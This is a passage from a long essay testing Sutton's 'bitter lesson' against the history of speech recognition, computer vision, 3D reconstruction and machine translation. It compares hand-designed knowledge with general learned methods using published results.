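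Harpy can still reasonably be counted as evidence for search. Erman and colleagues, who had designed the losing system, Hearsay-II, thought Harpy was more accurate partly because its efficient network let it examine more of the possible sentences. It could keep following a path despite several badly matching sounds, whereas Hearsay-II had to discard options earlier and sometimes discarded the right one. But they also credited Harpy's better rules for word boundaries, which are built-in knowledge, and more thorough debugging, which was easier because Harpy took little computation to run.

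In *Combining Linguistic with Statistical Methods in Automatic Speech Understanding* (1994), Patti Price of SRI International similarly traces the problems of the decade's knowledge-based systems to decisions that a module could not take back. If seven modules work in sequence and each is right 90% of the time, the final output is right less than half the time. Statistical models happened to offer a way to postpone decisions. Harpy also postponed them, but without transition probabilities, which suggests that in 1976 the joint search mattered more than the statistics. Harpy resembles Deep Blue in that human knowledge supplied the scores and a general search chose between the options.

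Some confusion about which system won comes from participants. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, called Dragon "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognizers in a speech more than thirty years later. The official comparison doesn't include Dragon, and Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. Jelinek also seems to have confused two projects, because his sample sentences for the 1970s are questions about naval ships, which were the subject of a test set from the 1980s.

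### How a hidden Markov recognizer works

IBM had started its own speech research in 1972. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared computers would soon be fast enough for every existing need, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing power. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory, and they treated speech as a message that arrives through a noisy channel. The recognizer has to find the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound X. By Bayes' rule,

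P(W | X) = P(W) × P(X | W) / P(X)

P(X) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the W that maximizes P(W) × P(X | W). P(W), the *language model*, is the probability that someone would say the words W. P(X | W), the *acoustic model*, is the probability that those words would produce the sound X. IBM's researchers later reused the formula for translation.

Suppose a recording is twice as probable if the speaker said "grade whales" as if the speaker said "grey whales", but "grey whales" is a thousand times as common. Multiplying the two probabilities for each phrase favors "grey whales" by 500 to 1. The system can make this comparison without first settling which sounds are in the recording.

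John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz explain the acoustic model in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*. Every 10 milliseconds, the program measures the sound's energy at each frequency. In the simplest version, it then replaces the measurement with the nearest of 256 stored templates, so a second of speech becomes a string of 100 symbols.

Each phoneme has a *hidden Markov model*, usually with three states that roughly correspond to its beginning, middle and end. At each time step, the model either stays in its current state, which allows for slow speech, or moves forward. Each state has its own probabilities for the 256 symbols. If the first symbol has a probability of 0.2 in state 1, the move to state 2 has a probability of 0.5, and the next symbol has a probability of 0.1 in state 2, the path so far has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. The states are called hidden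 because many paths could have produced the same symbols.

A pronunciation dictionary joins phoneme models into words, and the language model joins words into sentences. The number of paths through the states grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but the program doesn't have to check them all, because what happens after a given state depends only on that state. At each time step, the *Viterbi algorithm* keeps only the best path into each state. Programs often combine it with Harpy's beam search.

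IBM estimated the language model by counting word sequences in a large text. A *trigram* model calculates the probability of a word given the two words before it by dividing the number of times all three occur in sequence by the number of times the first two do. Any three-word sequence missing from the text would then get a probability of zero, and the recognizer could never output it. IBM therefore used a weighted average of the three-word, two-word and one-word frequencies.

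Training the acoustic model requires recordings, transcripts and the dictionary, but nobody has to mark where each phoneme begins. The training algorithm starts from a rough model, estimates how the states line up with the sound, and updates the probabilities to match. It repeats these last two steps, usually about five times.

People still supplied the list of phonemes, the dictionary, the number of states and the frequency measurements. They also built some phonetics into the models. The tongue starts moving towards the next sound while it is still making the current one, so neighboring sounds affect each other. A vowel after "r", for example, differs from the same vowel after "w". Using a separate model of a phoneme for each combination of neighbors cut the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken) by about half. This knowledge helped because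 designers used it to decide what to estimate, and then estimated the values from data.

Hidden Markov models spread after 1984, when ARPA began another speech program that tested all participants on the same recordings. Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, describes Sphinx, a 1987 system from Carnegie Mellon that combined Dragon's hidden Markov models with Harpy's beam search and could recognize speech from people it had not been trained on. Error rates in the ARPA program fell fivefold in five years. Makhoul and Schwartz credit better models, shared data and faster experiments. Quicker computers and search algorithms let researchers run a large test overnight.

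More training data did not reliably help at this stage. On the naval test set, where the training and test sentences followed the same patterns, quadrupling the training speech halved the error. On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the data brought no significant improvement. Makhoul and Schwartz suspected that the models would have to become more complex before they could benefit from more data.

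### Jelinek and the linguists

The field's best-known joke about built-in knowledge is Jelinek's remark, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics* (Cox, 2010) traces it to a 1988 talk on evaluating grammars. Jelinek also discussed its origin in a 1996 article, according to *Very sad news* (2010), a blog post about his death. The wording is uncertain, and Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* has a milder version, in which the recognition rate goes up anytime a linguist leaves the group.

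His 2009 speech fits the milder version better. Managers lent the speech group three linguists in 1972, and all three returned to their old department around 1978. One of them, Stan Petrick, had promised to "just make a little grammar" for ordinary English but never did, and the group turned to trigrams instead.

Jelinek spent years trying to disown the remark's apparent meaning, and he called a 2004 lecture "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists". As a student, he had wanted to switch to linguistics after sitting in on Noam Chomsky's lectures. He says his group was "sure" that grammar would eventually beat trigrams. In 1987 the group paid for a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, so that a program could learn grammar from examples. The group hoped that parts of speech would help predict the next word, but they didn't. Jelinek objected to rules that nobody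 had estimated from data, and the evidence from his own group supports his objection.

### Deep networks and end-to-end training

By the 1990s most recognizers had replaced the 256 templates with *Gaussian mixtures*, which describe the range of sounds a state can produce as a sum of bell curves. Between 2010 and 2012, deep neural networks replaced the mixtures. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues compared the two on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. Trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the Gaussian system had a word error rate of 27.4% and the neural network 18.5%. A Gaussian system needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%.

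The rest of the system stayed the same, including the hidden Markov states and the dictionary. Engineers had been compressing each frequency measurement into about a dozen numbers called cepstral coefficients, which are largely uncorrelated and therefore easy to describe with simple bell curves. Deep networks work better with the less processed measurements, and Huang and colleagues report that researchers went back to them. The compression was partly a remedy for a weakness of Gaussian mixtures, though it had looked like knowledge about speech.

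Baidu's *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) then removed the phonemes, the dictionary and the hidden Markov model. Its network takes in audio and outputs either a letter or a blank for every time step. The program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" both become "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript. Deep Speech therefore didn't need an older recognizer to line up each recording with its phonemes first, as earlier deep networks usually had. It reached a 16.0% error rate on a test that combined Switchboard with harder calls between friends and relatives. It still used a separate language model based on word counts.

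Removing the pronunciation dictionary did not immediately improve accuracy in every setting. The deep networks that reached about 5% error on Switchboard in 2017, which Spicer calls human-level, mostly kept the dictionary and hidden Markov states. In *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (2019), Lüscher, Beck and colleagues compared a hybrid of this kind with an end-to-end network on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. The hybrid's error was 15% lower on clear recordings and 40% lower on difficult ones, and its lead grew when both systems were trained on only 100 hours. This is the pattern expected of a crossover point, with built-in knowledge helping most when data are scarce.

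The amount of labeled speech that end-to-end networks needed to beat hybrids then fell. In 2020 Google's Conformer, an end-to-end network, had a word error rate of 3.9% on the difficult recordings, compared with 5.0% for the hybrid trained on the same labeled speech. Conformer had a better architecture, and its training hid random stretches of time and frequency to keep the network from memorizing the recordings. General methods can therefore overtake built-in knowledge without more labeled data if researchers find better ways to learn from the data they have.

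*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio, with whatever transcripts came with it, instead of a carefully prepared dataset. OpenAI used simple rules to filter out the worst transcripts, such as those that another speech recognizer had evidently produced. Whisper was about as accurate on LibriSpeech as a good model trained on LibriSpeech itself. But the specialized model had learned patterns particular to that dataset, and on other English test sets Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average.

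Whisper also introduced a new kind of error. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Whisper predicts each word partly from the words before it, so it can continue to produce fluent text during a silence.

### The mel scale and its learned replacements

Whisper's input is a *mel spectrogram*, a grid that shows the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. A speech engineer in 1980 would have been familiar with this kind of input. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates the inner ear by spacing frequencies evenly up to about 1,000 hertz and logarithmically above that. People could remove this designed feature, because networks can learn their own measurements from the raw sound wave.

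Removing the mel scale has brought only small gains. Google researchers (Sainath, Weiss and colleagues) reported in 2015 that a network given the raw wave matched one given mel features when trained on 2,000 hours of speech. Giving a network both reduced errors by 3%. Nottingham, in *The bitter lesson six years on*, argues that Facebook's 2020 system wav2vec 2.0, which learns from the raw wave, made the older pipeline of cepstral coefficients and hidden Markov models obsolete. That is fair for the pipeline, but Whisper still used the mel scale two years later. The scale discards little that a recognizer needs and makes the input much smaller, so using it probably reduces accuracy very little.

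More importantly, wav2vec 2.0 could learn from speech without transcripts. It hides parts of a recording and trains a network to pick the correct content for each gap from a set of alternatives. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech and then ten minutes of transcribed speech, the network reached a word error rate of 4.8% on LibriSpeech's clear recordings, with the help of a language model.

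### Systems of 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of English recognizers, with an average word error rate of 5.6%, compared with 7.4% for Whisper large-v3. Canary-Qwen connects a Conformer-style network, which processes a mel spectrogram, to a large language model that writes the transcript. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, from January 2026, has a similar structure and covers 52 languages and dialects. Both designs revive IBM's idea of learning about word sequences from text alone, but with a far more capable model than trigrams.

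Languages with few recordings are a harder test for general methods, which have less to learn from. Radford and colleagues estimated that Whisper's error rate in a language halves with every 16-fold increase in training data for that language. At that rate, Whisper would need 2,560 hours of transcribed speech to cut its error rate to a quarter in a language that now has 10 hours, and most of the world's languages have far less than that.

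Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a larger version of wav2vec 2.0, trained on 4.3 million hours of mostly untranscribed speech. It covers more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no earlier recognizer had supported. Its largest model gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the supported languages, but in only 36% of those with under 10 hours of transcribed speech. Meta paid speakers of the new languages to record and transcribe speech, so each language still required human effort, but this effort went into providing examples rather than writing pronunciation rules. Users can also add an unsupported language by giving the model a few transcribed recordings, although the results are much less accurate than for languages in its training data.

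## Computer vision: from designed features to learned ones

Computer vision's hand-designed features discarded much more information than the mel scale does. Learned features replaced them within a few years of a 2012 contest.

That contest was the ImageNet challenge. Its organizers gave every team about 1.2 million photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog. Each program then made five guesses at the category of each new photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

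### A recognizer with designed features

The University of Oxford's 2012 entry used what the team called a "conventional pipeline", which ImageNet describes alongside the official results. It worked in four stages:

1. The program cut each photograph into a large number of small, overlapping patches of several sizes.
2. It described each patch with *SIFT*, a feature that David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced in 1999. SIFT measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. It divides the patch into a 4-by-4 grid and adds up the changes in each cell separately for eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers. A second feature recorded the patch's colors.
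3. It pooled all the patches into one description of fixed length, called a *Fisher vector*. The team had first fitted a statistical model with 1,024 typical kinds of patch. For each kind, the vector records how the photograph's own patches differ from the typical one, both on average and in how much they vary. Each patch came to 66 numbers after compression, including its position, so the vector had 66 × 2 × 1,024 numbers, or about 135,000. The color feature added as many again.
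4. For each category, a linear classifier multiplied every number by a learned weight and added up the results. The five categories with the highest totals were the program's guesses.

*HOG* (histogram of oriented gradients) is closely related to SIFT. Both add up brightness changes by direction, but HOG does so over a larger window, so it preserves the layout of an outline, such as that of a standing person. The University of Tokyo's team used it to locate objects in photographs.

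Only the fourth stage learned from the labels. People designed the second stage entirely, and the third used data to find common kinds of patch but ignored the labels. SIFT's design reflects sensible beliefs about images, for example that edges matter more than overall brightness and that an edge's exact position within a cell doesn't matter. But if two breeds of dog differ only in something the features leave out, the classifier can't learn to tell them apart, however many photographs it trains on, so the features set a lower limit on the whole system's error.

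In a separate contest on dog breeds, the University of Jena entered a system with very specific built-in knowledge. To find each dog's head, it looked for three circles forming a triangle, which represented the two eyes and the nose. The team reported that this detector failed on dark fur, in bad light and when the head was out of the picture. Jena came last of the three teams, behind two that used Fisher vectors and no knowledge of dogs' faces. The systems differed in other ways too, so the head detector may not explain the result.

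### AlexNet

The winning program, now known as AlexNet, came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. These are the best results of the leading teams:

| Team | Features | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training images | Learned | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the supplied images only | Learned | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | Designed (four kinds, combined) | 26.2% |
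| Oxford | Designed | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Designed | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Designed | 29.6% |

AlexNet's 16.4% error rate is a fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's 26.2% than the 15.3% people usually quote. AlexNet also beat Tokyo's program on nearly all categories. The three best systems with designed features were within one percentage point of each other, and a similar system had won the previous year with about 26%. That looks like the leveling off Sutton describes, although two years of results are limited evidence.

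AlexNet is a convolutional network that starts from the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, which are grids of learned numbers that each cover 11 by 11 pixels. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. Four more convolutional layers detect patterns in the previous layer's maps, and three fully connected layers turn the result into a probability for each category. During training, each wrong answer leads to small changes in all 60 million of the network's adjustable numbers, including the first layer's filters, whereas in Oxford's system it could change the classifier's weights but not SIFT.

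Oxford's classifier had about 270 million weights, or 270,000 for each of 1,000 categories. That was more than four times as many as AlexNet had, so AlexNet didn't win by having more weights. AlexNet could learn at every stage, while Oxford's system could learn only at the last. The stages themselves were fairly similar. In *Deep Fisher Kernels*, Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert break the older pipeline down into alternating linear and non-linear steps, much like the layers of a neural network.

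*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) showed that many of AlexNet's first-layer filters became edge detectors during training. The designers of SIFT had evidently been right to start with edges. Deciding what to compute from the edges was harder, and the learned layers did that much better than human designers had.

Banks had used convolutional networks to read checks in the 1990s, but labeled photographs and computation had since become more plentiful. A network with 60 million adjustable numbers can easily memorize a small dataset. Even with 1.2 million photographs, the team had to add shifted and mirrored copies and switch off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing them. Training took about a week on two graphics processors, chips built for video games that carry out many multiplications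 at once. The chips' memory limited the size of the network. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected that faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. The winning error rate fell to about 3.6% by 2015, but by then researchers had also found much better ways to build deep networks.

### Is convolution built-in knowledge?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within days. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he pointed out that people designed convolution to handle the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He argued that making a network learn this too would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude".

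Convolution reduces the number of parameters a network has to learn by using the same filters across the whole image. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 parameters, which it applies at 55 × 55 positions. If each position had its own filters, the layer would need about 106 million, and a network that had learned to recognize a dog's ear on the left of an image would have to learn it again on the right.

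Brooks also argued that human knowledge had merely moved into the architecture, which people choose, and the labels they give to enormous training sets. He called it "sleight of hand" not to count this human work. As an example of knowledge that networks lacked, he cited a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in most kinds of light.

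*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) soon tested his claim about convolution directly. It applied the transformer, a network design for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting Vision Transformer cuts a photograph into squares, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and treats them like the words of a sentence. In each layer, the network calculates how relevant every square is to every other and passes information between them accordingly. Even in the first layer, a square in one corner can receive information from the opposite corner, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small area. The network has to learn from the photographs which squares are neighbors.

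The result depended on the amount of training data. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer was less accurate than convolutional networks. A second experiment used random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million labeled images to compare a transformer with a convolutional network that took about as much computation. The transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more.

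Brooks was right that convolution greatly reduces the learning required, but it mostly reduced the amount of data needed. With all 303 million images, the transformer needed between a quarter and half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. It had also learned some of what convolution builds in. Squares that were close together had similar position codes, and parts of the early layers used information only from nearby squares.

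Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids, which put a convolutional network, with its built-in knowledge of images, in front of a transformer. The hybrids did slightly better than pure transformers when computation was limited, but the difference disappeared in larger models.

The crossover point also depends on the training method. Within months, Facebook's DeiT made transformers competitive using only ImageNet's 1.3 million images. It altered the photographs much more heavily during training, and its best version also learned to imitate a convolutional network. Both techniques reintroduce knowledge about images through the training instead of the architecture.

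### Convolutional networks at equal compute

The convolutional networks in the 2020 comparison were versions of a 2015 design, which weakened the comparison. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernized such a network step by step, without adding the transformer's attention layers, and found that it could compete with leading vision transformers.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023) then tested convolutional networks with amounts of data and computation that had previously gone to transformers. They trained a family of these networks, NFNets, on about 4 billion labeled images and compared the best one with published transformers. Accuracy here is for a single guess on ImageNet, and the computation figures for transformers are estimates.

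| Network | Type | Accuracy | Cost in TPU-v4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The networks are practically equal, although the comparison slightly favors the NFNets, which Google had optimized for this type of chip. Smith and colleagues conclude that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter more than the choice between sensible designs. But the result fits only the weaker form of Sutton's argument. If built-in knowledge inhibited progress, convolutional networks should have fallen behind by 4 billion images, and they hadn't. This may be because, as a commenter on Brooks's post suggested, useful built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.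 Convolution rules out very little that a vision system needs, while SIFT ruled out a lot.

Transformers have become the usual choice anyway, partly because the same components can process text and images, which makes it easier to build one model for both. Convolution remains common where computation is limited. When Meta released DINOv3 in 2025, for example, its largest model was a transformer with 7 billion parameters, but Meta also trained small convolutional networks to imitate it. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images without labels, which weakens Brooks's point that people put their knowledge into the labels, though people still chose the images and the training method.

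### 3D reconstruction

Explicit geometry lasted longer in reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs than designed features did in recognition, partly because the geometry of cameras is known exactly. Designed features for recognition were always guesses, since nobody had a correct theory of what makes a dog look like a dog. In reconstruction, the distance to a point can be calculated with a formula that more computation can't improve. Suppose two cameras are 10 centimeters apart and point the same way, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If a point appears 20 pixels further left in one picture than in the other, it is 1,000 × 0.1 / 20 = 5 meters away.

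The difficulty is that a program usually doesn't know where the cameras were. The standard solution is a sequence of steps called *structure from motion*, and its most popular implementation is a program called COLMAP:

1. Find distinctive points in each photograph and describe them, traditionally with SIFT.
2. Match the points between photographs, and discard matches that no pair of camera positions could explain.
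3. Work out the cameras' relative positions from the remaining matches, and the position of each point from where its lines of sight meet.
4. Adjust all the cameras and points together until the points, projected back into the photographs, land as close as possible to where the program saw them. This step is called *bundle adjustment*.
5. Use the camera positions to work out the depth of the remaining pixels.

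The geometry is exact, but the matches contain errors. *DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) observes that every step passes its errors to the next, and that the process often fails with few photographs, shiny surfaces or too little camera movement. Price had made a similar complaint about speech recognizers built as a chain of modules.

DUSt3R replaces most of the chain with a transformer. It takes two photographs and predicts a 3D position for every pixel in both, measured from the first camera. The network learned the laws of perspective from 8.5 million pairs of images with known geometry, and nothing in its design enforces them. For more than two photographs, a separate procedure aligns the predictions from different pairs with one another.

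VGGT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also removes the alignment. It processes one to hundreds of photographs in a single pass and outputs the cameras, depths and 3D points together. Training used 17 datasets and took nine days on 64 graphics processors. The table compares how well the methods estimate camera positions from ten photographs of a scene, using two collections of videos, RealEstate10K and CO3Dv2. Scores run from 0 to 100.

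| Method | RealEstate10K | CO3Dv2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP, with learned point matching | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15 seconds |
| DUSt3R | 67.7 | 76.7 | 7 seconds |
| VGGT | 85.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 seconds |
| VGGT, then bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | 1.8 seconds |

These scores make COLMAP look worse than it is. The correct answers for CO3Dv2 came from COLMAP, using 200 frames of each video, so the test measures how closely each method, given ten frames, matches COLMAP's results from 200. Learned methods do far better with few photographs because they can use what they have learned about how rooms and objects usually look. The scores are little evidence of which is better with many photographs.

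On DTU, a set of precisely scanned objects, the results were closer. Gipuma, a hand-designed method that receives the true camera positions, placed its points an average of 0.28 millimeters from the real surface. VGGT, which estimates the camera positions itself, placed its points an average of 0.39 millimeters away. But Gipuma left larger gaps. The average distance from a point on the real surface to the nearest reconstructed point was 0.87 millimeters for Gipuma and 0.37 for VGGT. DUSt3R was much less accurate than either.

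Explicit geometry also helps VGGT. Its 3D points are more accurate when a formula calculates them from the predicted depths and cameras than when the network predicts them directly. Bundle adjustment, the central step of the older pipeline, brings a larger gain (last row of the table). It takes less than two seconds because the network provides a good starting estimate.

In 2026 people still use the older pipeline for several jobs:

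- **Large collections.** VGGT needs 41 gigabytes of memory for 200 photographs and about 0.2 more for each additional one. At that rate, an aerial survey with 2,000 photographs would need about 400 gigabytes, several times what one graphics processor holds.
- **Precise measurement.** Surveyors and engineers need to know how large the error of a measurement might be, and bundle adjustment gives them a standard way to estimate it.
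- **Unusual cameras.** The original VGGT doesn't support fisheye or panoramic images, while COLMAP has camera models for fisheye lenses.
- **Training data.** Some of the 3D data that DUSt3R and VGGT learned from came from structure-from-motion software.

Researchers disagree about how much of this will last. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT argues that 3D representations are hand-crafted and that learned ones will replace them. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post that supports him, highlights his prediction that even explicit camera positions "will go, too". *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a laboratory at Brown University, objects that 3D shape is a measurable property of the world, unlike a grammar written by linguists. It adds that DUSt3R and VGGT learned from 8 to 20 million examples, whereas image generators need billions, but concedes that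 both models also benefited from earlier training on ordinary images.

Objects do have real shapes, as the reply says, but that doesn't settle whether a program should represent shape explicitly. A robot might learn to pick up a cup without calculating the cup's coordinates. For now, some robotics researchers are taking a middle course. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) starts from VGGT's trained network, so the robot's controller begins with a learned representation of 3D space.

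### What vision models still get wrong

Current models that handle both text and images can answer questions that no system with designed features could have attempted, but they also make mistakes that people find baffling. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures how often they make such mistakes. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

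Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models tested answer 96% to 98% correctly. When a model must answer all four variants correctly on every repeated try, the five models' average falls to 85.8%. The best result is 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each group started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

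Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models can nearly always find the right answer at least once in several tries, so their main problem is consistency. *HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that models lack some visual abilities altogether. People can solve all 2,876 of its questions about images, but the strongest of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly with three tries at each.

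More computation has not reliably solved the problem so far. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer before answering helped far less with images than with text, probably because the reasoning works from what the network has already extracted from the image. If the early layers miss the steam above a mug, further reasoning can't recover it, just as Oxford's classifier couldn't recover what SIFT had left out.

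## Machine translation: from grammar rules to trained networks

Sutton's essay doesn't discuss machine translation, so the field is a useful check on his argument. Researchers have changed their main method three times, from rules to statistics, then to neural networks designed for translation, and most recently to general language models.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) illustrates the difference between two kinds of system with a short German sentence from a collection of subtitles, "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you").

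### Rules written by linguists

A typical rule-based system translates the sentence in three steps:

1. **Analysis.** The dictionary lists "schaue" as a form of "schauen", to look, and the missing subject suggests a command. "Um" and "herum" are two halves of one preposition, and "dich" is the object form of "you".
2. **Transfer.** The program replaces "schauen" with "look" and applies a rule that turns "um X herum" into "around X".
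3. **Generation.** Rules of English grammar pick the plain form of the verb for a command and put the words in order.

Linguists wrote the rules and dictionaries for early machine translation programs, which learned nothing from text. Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated this approach in 1954 with six rules and 250 words of Russian. Systran, a much larger descendant of that system, translated most of the languages on Google's website until 2007.

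The main difficulty with hand-written rules is ambiguity. The German word "um" means "at" before a time of day and "in order to" before certain clauses, so someone has to write a test for each case, and every new rule can break sentences the system used to translate correctly. Ambiguity is a much smaller problem in a narrow domain such as weather forecasts, which use few words in few patterns. Canada's Météo system translated forecasts from English into French for about two decades, until 2001.

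### IBM's word-based models

Around 1990, IBM's researchers applied their speech recognition formula to French and English, replacing the acoustic model with a translation model. For our German example, the program would look for a sentence that is probable English under the language model and likely to have produced the German under the translation model.

In the more advanced versions of the translation model, each English word produces zero or more foreign words, which the model then arranges in order. For example, "look" produces "schaue", "you" produces "dich", and "around" produces "um" and "herum".

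The program estimates these probabilities from existing translations, without anyone marking which word matches which. Suppose it has only two pairs, "das Haus" with "the house" and "das Buch" with "the book". It starts by treating all matches within a pair as equally likely. "The" appears with "das" twice and with "Haus" and "Buch" once each, so after one round of counting, "das" has a probability of 0.5 as the translation of "the", and the other two have 0.25 each. "Haus" now looks more likely to match "house" than "the". After a second round, the probability of "das" rises to 0.6, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

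People still supplied the translated sentences from the Canadian parliament and the idea that one word can produce several in translation. Everything in the word tables came from the text. For example, IBM's model gave "bravo" a 99% probability as the translation of "hear", because members shout "Hear, hear!" and the French record has "Bravo!" This translation is correct for parliament but would be wrong in almost any other text.

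Statistical systems didn't immediately surpass rule-based ones. In ARPA's 1993 tests, IBM's statistical system produced more fluent English than the rule-based Systran but preserved less of the meaning. By then IBM had also added some grammar to its system, including a step that reduced inflected words to their dictionary forms.

### Phrases and very large language models

A word-based model must connect "um" and "herum" anew in every sentence. Phrase-based systems, which became standard in the 2000s, store whole word sequences instead. Training aligns the words in each sentence pair, as IBM's procedure did, and then collects all the short sequences that match. If "um dich herum" appears opposite "around you" often enough, the pair goes into a table with its probability. Linguists supplied almost nothing, but engineers chose which scores to combine, such as the phrase probabilities and the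 language model's score.

A language model learns from English text alone, which is far more plentiful than translations. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google investigated how much it would help to use far more English text. Their models predicted each word from up to four previous words. Like IBM's trigrams, the models needed *smoothing*, a way to score sequences missing from the text.

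The best method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, takes a little probability away from the sequences that occurred and shares it out according to how many different words each word has followed, rather than how often it appears. "Francisco", for example, is common but nearly always follows "San", so it gets a low probability after an unfamiliar word.

Google's researchers called their alternative Stupid Backoff. To score "you" after "look around", it divides the count of "look around you" by the count of "look around". If "look around you" never occurred, it drops "look", divides the count of "around you" by the count of "around", and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities.

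With little text, Kneser-Ney produced clearly better translations than the cruder Stupid Backoff. The difference had almost disappeared by 31 billion words, the largest amount on which the team trained both. Training on that much text with 400 machines took two days for Kneser-Ney and eight hours for Stupid Backoff. The team then trained only Stupid Backoff on 1.8 trillion words, and translations were still improving slowly. Stupid Backoff never overtook Kneser-Ney on equal text, but it was fast enough for Google to run on about 60 times as much. Kneser-Ney, like Stupid Backoff, is a general method that contains no knowledge of English. It estimates rare events better, but more data made even that refinement less important.

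### Why syntax helped, and why researchers dropped it

A phrase table that contains "um dich herum" doesn't help translate "um den alten Turm herum" ("around the old tower"), unless that phrase also occurred in the training text. *Hierarchical* systems solved this by learning patterns with gaps, such as "um X herum" for "around X". A linguist would write the same rule, but the program extracted it from translated text. Syntax-based systems also used a grammatical parser to label the gaps, so that X, for example, had to be a noun phrase.

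According to Koehn and Knowles, both types outperformed phrase-based systems for pairs such as Chinese–English and German–English, which differ greatly in word order. German often puts a verb at the end of its clause, and Chinese puts a relative clause before the noun it describes. Phrase-based programs usually moved phrases by only a few words, because searching over longer moves took too much computation. A syntactic rule can move a whole clause in one step. French and Spanish word order is closer to that of English, so there was less to gain from syntactic rules.

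Syntax could also do harm. In 2003, Koehn and two colleagues tried keeping only phrases that a grammarian would recognize as units, and translations got worse. The German "es gibt" means "there is", but neither is a grammatical unit, so the restricted system had to discard the pair. Knowledge clearly inhibited progress here because it was used to exclude useful phrases. The grammar itself was accurate, and it often helped when systems used it as additional information.

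Neural networks then solved the same problem without explicit syntax. A neural system processes the entire source sentence before it produces the first word of the translation, so it can use a verb at the far end as easily as a nearby one. It also avoids the drawbacks of parsers, which make mistakes and usually learn from sentences that linguists have analyzed by hand. Few languages have many such sentences. At the 2016 WMT conference, which runs the field's main annual comparison, the University of Edinburgh's neural system beat the university's syntax-based system for English–German.

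### Neural networks and Google's switch

A neural translator of 2016 first converts each piece of the German sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. A second part of the network produces the English one piece at a time. Before each English piece, a mechanism called *attention* gives every German piece a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each German piece's numbers by its weight and adds up the results. When the network is about to produce "around", most of the weight might fall on "um" and "herum". Training adjusts the whole system together to make the correct next piece more probable.

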